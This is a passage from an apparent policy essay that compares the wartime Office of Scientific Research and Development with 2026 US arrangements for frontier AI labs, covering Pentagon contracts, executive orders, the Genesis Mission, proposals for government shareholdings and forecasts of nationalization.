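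Three days after the deal, OpenAI announced an additional clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys. It also said the National Security Agency (NSA) and the department's other intelligence agencies could not use its services without a new agreement.

The contract bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they exist today, so a later policy change would not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this. The sentence on testing autonomous systems cites a Pentagon directive by its 2023 date, but the sentence on human control gives no date for the rules it refers to, so a government lawyer could argue that it follows whatever policy is in force at the time.

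Google accepted broader terms. Its contract states that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to The Information, quoted in eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*. But Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and must help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". His criticism seems fair, because "should not" in a contract usually expresses an expectation rather than an obligation, and Google gave up the means of enforcing it.

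None of the published terms transfers a model to the government. Google's position is close to that of an OSRD contractor, while OpenAI has more influence. The Navy could use a radar set from MIT however it liked, but OpenAI's filters stay between the military and the model if the terms OpenAI published in February still apply. Warren asked about that too.

### Early access to new models

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It deals mainly with cyberattacks, because models such as Anthropic's Mythos had become very good at finding weaknesses in software. Trump told several agencies to create classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

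A developer can let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners. The order calls for protecting the developer's intellectual property and confidential information. Developers may decline, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

The companies had won much of this before Trump signed. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Trump had planned to sign that version on 21 May but canceled hours beforehand after calls from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, who argued that a long review would slow American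 labs in their race with China. Companies had also forced the NDRC to rewrite its patent clause in 1940, but they did it by refusing contracts and negotiating with the committee, whereas company leaders in 2026 could call the president.

OSRD's confidential testing of malaria compounds is the closest wartime parallel to the government's 2026 tests of AI models. A lab can likewise learn how its model scores and keep its training methods private. But the malaria tests were meant to find a usable drug, while the 2026 tests are mainly meant to show how dangerous a model is before others get it.

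It is hard to judge how voluntary the scheme is. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that by late June OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models for review, and the White House was publicly pressing Meta to join. The order contains no penalty for staying out, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies outside the scheme may be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts or early access to other companies' models.

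Officials finished the detailed rules by their August deadline but would not disclose the contents or who had seen them, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The rules were still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The order also created a voluntary clearinghouse, under the Treasury, where AI companies and infrastructure operators can work together to find and fix software flaws. This is the closest current arrangement to OSRD's exchanges between competing companies, though it covers software flaws and not methods of building AI.

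### The June directive on national security

Three days later Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires the military and intelligence agencies to buy advanced models from several vendors and bring them into use quickly. The agencies must also ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

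Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against these policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's analysis, interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That would make the treatment of Anthropic a general policy, although the directive only ends a company's contracts and does not designate it a supply chain risk.

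The directive may also conflict with OpenAI's published terms, which let the company run its own filters and update them as it likes. This gives OpenAI some power to degrade or modify the system. The directive and the terms could be compatible if OpenAI now asks for approval before it changes a filter, but nobody outside the government and the company knows whether the department has renegotiated the contract.

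The companies can get government help in return. Trump told agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect their technology. The government may share intelligence on threats, help vet employees, strengthen data center security and do joint security research that companies cannot do alone. It may also help against distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its model on a better model's answers. This help is valuable to a lab whose main asset is a file that someone could copy. OSRD made a similar exchange when it helped the penicillin companies get scarce equipment.

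Trump also ordered the creation of a reserve of AI experts from outside the government. They would resemble the advisers whom employers lent to OSRD. Crowell points out that the directive leaves unclear how the reserve will work, what proprietary knowledge the government could obtain through it, and whether companies that want defense business will feel obliged to join.

Bush's group gave up the power to run its own laboratories, but Trump lets agencies build AI themselves when commercial products are unsuitable. The directive also calls for a plan for high-security government computing centers. How much the agencies can build depends on funding from Congress. A government with its own computers could more easily run a model without the company that made it, and it might eventually depend less on the labs.

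### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 to use AI for scientific research. The Department of Energy and its national laboratories are to build a platform that brings together the government's scientific data. *Trump orders 'Genesis Mission' for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs* (Beaumont, 2025) reported that the government was asking companies and universities to contribute their AI skills to problems in engineering, energy and national security. The platform will use both private and national laboratory supercomputers.

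This is the current arrangement most like OSRD. The government chooses the problems, outside scientists help solve them, and companies take part by agreement. But its structure also owes much to the Army's uranium project. The Energy Department inherited the laboratory network that began with Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, and the companies are joining a government program at the government's own sites, whereas OSRD sent its money to universities and firms.

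Officials said the money came from the tax and spending law of July 2025, but Beaumont's report gives no amounts and no terms for who would own discoveries. Ownership could become as difficult to settle as it was in 1940, because a discovery might depend on a company's model, a university's idea and the government's data. Officials promised controls to protect sensitive information.

The national laboratories often work with companies through cooperative research and development agreements, which let a federal laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities to a joint project but not give the company money. Much like the drug firms that signed OSRD's unfunded penicillin contracts, a company that joined on these terms would pay its own researchers and get access to things it could not easily buy.

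In June, Trump directed the secretary of energy to use the Genesis Mission for national security as well. The Energy Department already makes nuclear weapons and runs civilian science, so it could take on more military work without handing it to another agency, as OSRD did with its uranium research.

### An accord and a task force

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Anthropic signed even though the Pentagon was still excluding it. Each company promised to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of its board review the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means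 a company could ignore it without breaking the law. The text leaves open turning the commitments into legislation later. The companies gave up no property and, for the time being, avoided stricter rules.

Five days later Trump created the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include Emil Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group coordinates federal work on AI, consults companies, consumers, and religious organizations, and reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

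Clayton's group has access to the president, as OSRD did, but little else in common with Bush's agency. Its reported duties do not include signing research contracts or spending a research budget. Scientists and engineers dominated the NDRC, but none of the new group's four named members made a career in research. The group may still influence policy, because Michael deals with the labs for the Pentagon and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. The participating companies give the group information and advice, and the departments still decide what to fund or buy.

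### Reports of a government shareholding

On 5 June, the day he signed the national security directive, Trump told reporters that his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake, which he described as "a partnership with the American public". Reuters, citing the news site NOTUS, reported that senior officials had already held preliminary talks with companies about buying shares. A few days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill to impose a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in stock. Buntz reported all three developments. They are evidence that the idea had support in both parties, but not that the government had agreed to buy anything.

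OSRD took no shares in its contractors. The nearest wartime case of government ownership is General Aniline and Film, whose German-controlled shares the government seized. Sanders argues that the public should share the wealth from AI because AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge. Kilgore argued more narrowly in the 1940s that the public should own inventions it had paid for. His argument would give the government little claim on today's labs, which have raised most of their money privately.

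The effect of a government shareholding would depend on its size and voting rights. A small stake would give the public some of the profits, but the Army would still need a contract to use a company's models. A stake large enough to choose the directors would come close to nationalization, because those directors could accept whatever terms the government wanted. Even a small stake might drive away customers abroad. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, predicted that nobody would trust an American AI company partly owned by the US government. That is probably too strong, but foreign governments would have reason to ask who could see their data.

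### OSRD's functions and who performs them now

| Function | OSRD | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Its committees, with requests from the Army and Navy | The Energy Department for the Genesis Mission. Defense agencies choose uses for existing models, and the labs choose most of their own research |
| Picking performers | Its staff, starting from a national survey | The Defense Department picks suppliers, by criteria it has not published |
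| Paying for research | Contractors' costs and overhead, more than $536 million in all | Mostly the companies. The Energy Department funds the Genesis Mission |
| Sharing results among rivals | Malaria survey, penicillin contracts and joint laboratories | A clearinghouse for software flaws, but none for methods of building AI |
| Getting results into use | Liaison officers and engineers working with manufacturers | The Defense Department's AI platform and classified networks |
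| Direct access to the president | Bush | Clayton's task force and the heads of the companies |

No organization currently arranges for competing AI labs to share research, and no agency pays the leading labs for their main research as OSRD paid MIT for radar. The labs do that research anyway, so the lack of public money makes little difference while the military wants roughly what commercial customers want. It would matter more if the military needed something with no civilian market, such as a model trained for a single weapon system. The Defense Department could commission such work, but it would negotiate with each lab separately, and the June directive contains no mechanism for passing one lab's results to another.

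By contrast, the government is now very good at getting AI into use. The Defense Department says that more than 1.3 million of its people used its AI platform in the first five months. That number does not show whether the AI helped them, and Warren complained that the department was treating usage as proof of success. OSRD's radar scientists spent years helping companies turn a working prototype into something a factory could build, whereas AI companies deliver a finished product that the department mainly has to approve and install.

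Bush's staff openly picked the laboratories they thought could do the work. The Trump administration also makes such choices. The Pentagon selected eight suppliers, and officials help decide who gets early access to new models. However, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House summary of the June order, says the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

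### Vannevar Bush in the White House's science report

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, published a report that invokes Bush throughout (Kratsios 2026, in *Science*). The report answered a letter in which Trump compared his request to the one Roosevelt sent Bush near the end of the war. Bush's reply, *Science: The Endless Frontier* (1945), argued for permanent federal support of basic research, meaning research without an immediate practical use.

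Kratsios takes from the war the idea that the government should set a national goal and coordinate others to reach it. His example is the work on penicillin, which Bush had described as a "coordinated attack on special problems" by universities, medical schools and drug companies. Kratsios's short account fits the record but omits what the companies got in return. He wants the government to organize large projects again and to open its laboratories to private companies.

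Kratsios keeps the postwar system's principle that the government must pay for research that markets neglect. He rejects the "linear model", the idea that discoveries pass in order from basic research to applied research and then to industry. He argues that engineering problems now often lead to basic discoveries, and that companies make many of these discoveries. American companies spend about $700 billion a year on research and development, more than three times as much as the government and universities combined.

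The wartime laboratories support his view more strongly than he argues. Research and engineering overlapped at both the Radiation Laboratory and Hanford, rather than following the sequence people later associated with Bush's 1945 report.

Kratsios also criticizes slow funding, noting that some federal grants take almost two years. The NDRC was much faster. But he wants to support individual scientists ahead of established institutions, while OSRD sent most of its money to a few famous universities. He would fund a wider range of organizations and try several ways of choosing projects, some of which would let a single reviewer back an unusual idea.

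On AI, Kratsios calls for the government to "fully fund and expand" the Genesis Mission to double the productivity of American science within a decade. He also proposes industry consortia in which competitors would work on shared engineering problems with federal help, modeled on a group that semiconductor companies formed to develop a new way of printing circuits on chips. A similar consortium of AI labs could do what OSRD's malaria survey and penicillin contracts did. It would probably have to begin with problems such as security, where the labs lose little by sharing, because they compete on their training methods and Kratsios limits his proposal to "pre-competitive" work.

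## Where 1940s laboratories and frontier AI companies differ

A physicist at the Radiation Laboratory in 1943 worked on a problem the government had chosen, with equipment the government had bought, and built devices for the armed forces. Little of this is true of a researcher at a frontier AI lab in late 2026. Some of these differences would push a government at war to bargain with the labs, while others would make taking control of them easier or more tempting.

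### Money

OSRD paid its contractors' costs, and few universities could have done the work without that money. Gross and Sampat estimate that OSRD spent ten to a hundred times what the whole federal government had been investing in research before.

OSRD spent more than $9 billion, in 2022 dollars, over the entire war. A leading AI lab can now raise more than ten times that from investors in a few days. In November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and sold others privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The two sales raised about $117.6 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026).

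Anthropic took in $33.24 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. The Pentagon agreement it lost that spring was worth at most $200 million over two years, less than a quarter of one percent of its revenue at that rate. OSRD could interest a university by offering to pay its physicists, but a similar offer would mean little to a lab this rich. The government therefore seems more likely to buy finished models than to sign OSRD-style research contracts. To get the lab's researchers to work on a government problem, it would have to offer something other than money, as OSRD did with the penicillin companies, or compel the lab.

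AI companies stay independent only as long as investors and customers keep paying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, used the company's prospectus to put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the share sale, and even with the new money its cash would cover less than a third of those commitments. AI companies also depend on data center developers that borrow heavily, and the Milwaukee Sun reported fears that rising interest rates would make debt unaffordable for several of them. If a major war drove investors away, the government might be the only one able to pay these bills. It could then ask for shares or a say in what a company works on, and the company would find it hard to refuse.

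### Who learns of a discovery first

Because OSRD paid for research, it received the reports. In 2026 the government may learn of an important discovery only when a company chooses to disclose it. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they had always existed. The companies wrote that the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public.

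The encryption flaws that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found have military value because armed forces depend on cryptography to protect their own messages and try to break their enemies'. The NSA, which does both jobs for the United States, called the findings "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Yet the companies made the discoveries in their own testing programs, with private money.

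The companies told the government about their discoveries first. They have not named the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They wrote of "close consultation on what to disclose and when" with the government, so they did not decide all of this alone. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the companies and the administration coordinated their statements to calm markets after a week of contradictory warnings. It is not public whether the government received the full methods, or who would have had the final say in a disagreement.

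At MIT the government decided what was secret. It has less power over research it did not pay for, because the presidential order on classified information covers only what the government owns, produces or controls. Congress made an exception for atomic information in 1946, but it has passed no similar law for cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Those attacks did not affect any system in use. By December the company had more dangerous results and withheld the details.

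American physicists in 1940 offer a partial parallel to today's AI labs. They set up a committee to hold back papers on uranium fission before any law required it, as Henry Smyth described in his 1945 account. Like the AI labs, they had found something of military value, mostly without federal money, and chose secrecy themselves. Three years later the Army was running the research. But the physicists had gone to the government because they needed its money, which the AI labs do not.

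As long as the labs are willing to report what they find, the government has good reason to cooperate with them, because it needs their people to explain and extend the work. Jay Clayton, the head of the president's AI task force, responded to the December announcement by reminding companies of the voluntary accord they had signed in September. He might have been less patient with a lab that published a dangerous finding or hid one. A lab that was far ahead could also revive the wish for exclusive control that helped end OSRD's uranium contracts. The NSA publishes little about its own work, so outsiders cannot be sure that the companies knew more than it did about these flaws.

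### People, weights and computers

Scientists were OSRD's scarcest resource. Its programs competed for them with one another and with the armed services, and Gross and Sampat judge that manpower limited its choices more than funding did. A government that seized a physics laboratory in 1940 would have gained little if the physicists left.

An AI lab has skilled staff too, but its weights are a separate asset that anyone with access can copy. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored in one byte. The file would be one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and a connection carrying 10 billion bits a second would transfer it in a little over 13 minutes. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, passed details of the atomic bomb to Soviet agents, but the Soviet Union had to build its own plants before it could test a bomb in August 1949. Someone who stole a model's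 weights would need only enough computers to run them.

Some wartime assets were nearly as easy to move as a model's weights. The British brought the magnetron across the Atlantic in a box, and any company could grow the Peoria penicillin mold from a sample. But neither was useful without factories and the know-how to run them, whereas the weights already contain the results of the model's training.

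This is the difference that most favors direct control. A government could demand a copy of a model, run it on its own computers and leave the company's staff and property alone. It would also have a strong reason to impose security rules, because a theft could give an enemy the whole product at once. Labs have also begun to guard against distillation, a slower kind of copying. Analytics Insight, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are cooperating against it, and that companies are monitoring usage more closely and limiting large-scale queries.

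A copied model goes out of date quickly, however. Anthropic had a Mythos 5 within ten weeks of announcing the first Mythos. To get the next model as well, the government would need the lab's researchers to keep working, which is the same problem OSRD faced.

AI labs need expensive hardware, much of which belongs to other companies. Anthropic relies on systems from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, so seizing the lab would not give the government the machines it needs. The government could order the cloud companies to put military work first, much as the War Production Board allocated steel. Priority orders suit computing power because officials can count the hours that a data center supplies. The orders could also put pressure on a lab without changing its contracts, by leaving it with fewer computers.

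### From research to product

The Radiation Laboratory's submarine-hunting radar went from its first trial to a Navy order in about five months, which was quick for the time, and Raytheon then had to build it. Research and production were separate stages, usually in separate organizations, and the government could change its mind between them.

The gap between military and commercial use is much shorter for AI models than it was for the technologies of 1940s laboratories. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would soon release its Astra model widely, although it had reached what the company calls a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to limit the most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The same model was therefore about to become both an ordinary commercial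 product and a tool that a military might want to have or to keep from others.

The short distance between research and product in AI makes contracts easier in one respect. Research contracts failed for uranium partly because no private company would build the plants, whereas AI labs already build and sell the finished product. But a government worried about a new ability has little time to act between its discovery and its release, so it will want a say before the release. The current 30-day review of new models is voluntary, and making it compulsory would be an obvious step in a war.

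Frontier AI companies also use their products to do research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that its models help build better models, and says the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Wartime restrictions on a model could therefore slow work on its successor, whereas a restriction on radar sales would not have slowed the Radiation Laboratory's research.

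### Customers

In 2021 Gross and Sampat wrote that OSRD had a single customer, the military, which could help set priorities and order its own people to use the results. A year later they wrote that it had "not one customer but many", because the armed services had separate needs and Allied governments were also customers. Both descriptions are reasonable, since OSRD had many users but all of them worked for governments fighting the same war.

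More than a billion people now use AI, which gives the labs income that does not depend on the Pentagon. A government takeover could therefore disrupt hospitals, banks and software companies that had nothing to do with the war. Customers abroad would be the most likely to leave.

In June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access* (2026), the company disabled the models and said the government had given it no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic may have had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

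David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), expected the two sides to settle within 48 hours and then have the same argument again six weeks later. He thought the order would have a "chilling effect" on research, because other labs might hesitate to release a model if they could lose billions in revenue overnight. Foreign customers might also turn to suppliers in their own countries.

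OSRD never had to consider this, because its contractors did not sell secret weapons to the public. The wartime government did stop civilian car production, but that order freed steel and factories for weapons, while the June directive freed no resources. The directive shows that the government can control who uses a model without owning the company, which makes seizure less necessary, but it also took a whole product off the market.

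### Owners

MIT and Caltech, OSRD's two largest contractors, had no shareholders. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its IPO price, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (2026). Amazon and Google each hold stakes in Anthropic of more than $100 billion. OpenAI is still private, and its latest target valuation is $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

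These figures are a strong argument against nationalization, because the government would have to pay for what it took. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, describes the simplest method, taking all of a company's stock at the market price. For Anthropic, that would cost about fifty times the $30.4 billion the Defense Department requested under the Defense Production Act for 2027. Porcaro suggests the government might pay far less, but shareholders would challenge the price in court.

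Buying shares on the market would be slower and might not work. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's founders, through a special class of share, will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay. A government that owned a large block of ordinary shares could still lack control, and would then have to negotiate with the founders or get Congress to pass a law.

Investors also give the government an informal way to apply pressure. Anthropic's prospectus warned them of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). A public threat from the government can now cut the value of founders' and employees' shares within minutes. This probably makes a listed lab more willing to sign a contract on the government's terms, although Anthropic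 refused the Pentagon in February, when it was still private.

### Foreign staff and security clearances

The wartime laboratories depended heavily on foreigners. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the work on the first chain reaction in December 1942, and the United States was at war with Italy. British scientists worked at Los Alamos. The government accepted the security risk because it needed these scientists, and it limited what each person could learn. This did not always work. Klaus Fuchs, whom the British had vetted, gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos.

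AI labs also recruit from around the world, but the rules have become stricter. American security clearances normally go only to citizens. Under export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. An order like the June directive, which covered "all foreign nationals", could cut off a lab's foreign researchers from the models they had built if the government applied it literally.

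A contract avoids much of this problem. A lab can assign a small team of cleared citizens to classified work and keep everyone else on its ordinary models, as OpenAI does with the cleared engineers it sends to the Pentagon. Full government control would be harder with a foreign staff, because officials would have to clear, exclude or exempt everyone who worked on the main model. Officials who feared espionage more than delay might still accept the loss of some researchers, as Groves accepted slower work at Hanford in return for secrecy.

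### Were OSRD's company contractors so different?

Treating MIT as the typical OSRD contractor overstates the difference between 1940s laboratories and frontier AI companies. Western Electric, General Electric, RCA and DuPont also did research for OSRD. They had shareholders, patents, civilian customers and their own laboratories, and they knew more than the government about their products. Western Electric's parent, AT&T, was one of the most widely owned companies in the country.

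Companies in the 1940s did not depend on OSRD's money, most of which went to universities. An AI lab that insists on its own terms in 2026 is behaving much like the companies that refused OSRD's first patent clause, and OSRD still contracted with companies.

Besides ownership and money, 1940s companies and today's AI labs differ in the reward they could expect for wartime research. The prospect of production orders made research at cost worthwhile for a company like RCA, whose civilian business was shrinking anyway because of wartime limits on consumer goods. AI labs' civilian sales would probably continue during a war, and might grow, so the labs have less reason to accept a bad contract for the sake of later orders.

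The companies of the 1940s also made many products. General Electric made turbines, light bulbs and refrigerators, so it could share what it knew about radar tubes without risking the rest of its business. Anthropic sells access to one family of models, and handing over the weights would give away most of what its customers pay for. An AI lab could therefore lose its whole advantage through one badly written contract clause, while the companies of 1940 worried about losing the rights to particular inventions.

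Google resembles General Electric more than Anthropic does because its frontier lab is part of a much larger business. It also accepted broader military terms than OpenAI did. One example cannot show that size was the reason, but a government might reasonably expect easier terms from diversified companies than from labs that make only AI. The differences between MIT and today's labs therefore matter most for labs with no other business.

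### The COVID-19 comparison and the limits of the OSRD model

Gross and Sampat compared the OSRD with the American response to COVID-19 to test how far the OSRD model applies. In February 2020 Peter Navarro, an economic adviser to Trump, called for a "Manhattan Project" for vaccines. The program that followed, Operation Warp Speed, borrowed some wartime methods. It backed several types of vaccine at once and paid for factories before the trials were over.

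Most of the money went through the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a small agency for medical emergencies. By April 2021 its COVID-19 contracts had reached $26.5 billion, about three-quarters of it for vaccines. Many contracts included advance orders at fixed prices, so a company knew it would have a buyer if its vaccine worked. The program supported eight vaccines, and three were in use in the United States within about a year.

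Operation Warp Speed is a better precedent for dealing with AI labs than MIT's Radiation Laboratory. Companies did more of the government-funded research under Warp Speed than they had in the 1940s, partly because they now had the skills, so the government did not need to build a central laboratory. The companies owned valuable technology, and the government paid them, promised to buy the product and let them manage themselves. This supports the case for contracts with AI labs.

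In Operation Warp Speed, the government wanted as many people as possible to get the COVID-19 vaccines. A government at war might instead want to keep the best AI model, or a discovery made with it, from everyone else. Warp Speed did not face that conflict, so its success is little evidence that contracts would hold up under it.

The rest of the Covid-19 research response was less organized. Gross and Sampat note that there was no Warp Speed for tests, treatments or the safety of schools and workplaces. No body like OSRD's medical committee looked for gaps or stopped researchers from repeating one another's work. Many teams ran trials of hydroxychloroquine while competing for a limited number of patients. AI labs could waste effort in similar ways without a body that shares results among them, and their commercial rivalry would make the problem harder to fix than it was among university doctors.

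In a 2022 paper, Gross and Sampat compared OSRD with later research problems by asking the same questions about each. The last column of the table applies their questions to military use of AI.

| Question | OSRD | Manhattan Project and Apollo | COVID-19 | Military use of AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there one specific technical goal? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Who uses the results? | Many users within the military | One government customer | Many kinds of users, up to the whole population | Many military users, and over a billion civilians on related models |
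| Is it valuable to coordinate with other agencies and countries? | Yes | Not much | Yes | Yes, especially on security |
| Must users change how they work? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do private companies have a large part in putting results into use? | No | No | In some areas | Yes, since they install, update and sometimes filter the models |

AI resembles OSRD's broad range of problems more than the Manhattan Project, which had one product and one customer. The biggest difference from OSRD is the military's dependence on companies. During the war, the Navy could train its own radar operators and repair its own sets, but it now depends on AI companies for new versions of a model.

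Another limit they identify applies less to AI. They caution that research capacity has spread since the 1940s, from dozens of capable universities and hundreds of companies to nearly 300 research universities and thousands of companies in the United States alone. A small agency would find it much harder to survey them all now than Jewett and Conant did in 1940. Frontier AI, however, has become so concentrated that officials could meet the heads of all the leading American labs in one room, as Trump did in September. They could decide which labs to approach more easily than Bush could, but they would have more trouble replacing any that refused.

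Gross and Sampat also doubt that an agency like OSRD would work as well in a politically divided country. During the Second World War, the United States drafted more than 10 million men, and nearly every scientist had friends or relatives in uniform. That made people willing to leave their own research and work toward a common purpose. A war on that scale might have the same effect on AI researchers, but the fighting with Iran in 2026 did not. Anthropic sued the Pentagon during the fighting, with support from employees of OpenAI and Google.

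## What forecasters expect: contracts, compulsion or nationalization

Most people who publish forecasts about American AI labs expect the government to gain more control over the labs. They disagree about how much control it will gain, and whether it will do so through contracts, legal orders or ownership.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the part titled "The Project", he wrote that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He expected frightening demonstrations of AI to change the mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027, and officials to start asking whether they needed a new Manhattan Project.

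Aschenbrenner thought nationalization might happen but did not insist on it. He expected something closer to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The government, the labs and the cloud companies might form a joint venture, or the labs might agree "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) to merge. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would approve trillions of dollars for chips and power. He pointed out that private companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so by that standard his project would leave an unusual amount in private hands.

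His first main reason was that no company could protect its models from Chinese spies without the government's help. But the government could supply guards, vetting and secure buildings without choosing what the researchers work on. His second was that no unelected executive should command a technology that could overpower the military. This is a better argument for a government project, because whoever decides when to train the next model has some of that power before the military uses the technology.

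Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's predictions on 21 May 2026 in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. Most of the ones about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course. Most of the political ones had not come true: the labs had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions, and nobody had used the Defense Production Act to start a national project. All of this was still true in early December.

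Frightening demonstrations came with Anthropic's Mythos model in April and the encryption flaws in December. The government had responded to the earlier ones with voluntary tests, an accord and a task force. Aschenbrenner's deadline is still up to two years away, but officials have now seen some of the evidence he thought would lead to a project, and so far they have chosen looser arrangements.

### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

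In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A few months later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." The government had not started such a program by December 2026. The closest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which Wright's department runs, but its goal is not to build AGI before China does.

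Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, criticized the comparison with nuclear weapons, including the commission's version, but she thinks it is useful in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. However, a released model causes harm later, when many users misuse it. The government could keep the atomic bomb in its own stores, whereas a government that built a powerful general model would still have to decide who could use it. A Manhattan Project for AI would therefore give officials that decision without making it easier.

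*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) went further than the commission and described how such a program might operate. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists doubted that the government could run AI research day to day, so they proposed that the Department of Energy oversee the project, including its security and chain of command, while the labs did the research.

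They also wanted private investors to keep paying for it. Cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending. Investors would receive the profits from any model that the project judged safe to sell, perhaps divided according to each company's market value when the labs merged. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI. This nearly reverses OSRD's arrangement, in which the government paid for the research.

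None of this had happened as a single project by December 2026, although Trump's June directive offered the labs help with vetting employees and protecting data centers. Anthropic's share sale has made the plan harder to carry out, because public shareholders could now challenge any division of the profits.

### A workshop's percentages

Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to estimate how likely these outcomes are. For *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025), they held a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They asked about the first AI system that makes AI research ten times faster, assuming that someone in the United States builds it by 2035. A project counted as government-led if the government decided when training started and stopped, and also acquired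 the finished model.

The participants' average estimate was a 34 percent chance of a government-led project. They divided it among five forms:

| Form | Chance | A reason for it | A reason against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government leads a consortium of labs | 14% | Officials would not have to pick a winner | The companies are rivals |
| One company works under contract | 9% | The company already wants to build the system and may fear harsher measures if it refuses | The government would be favoring one competitor |
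| A government laboratory builds it | 4% | The government could ban private AGI research and hire the staff | Government laboratories lack the people and the computers |
| The government nationalizes a company partway through | 4% | A sudden disaster might demand quick action | Employees might resign in protest |
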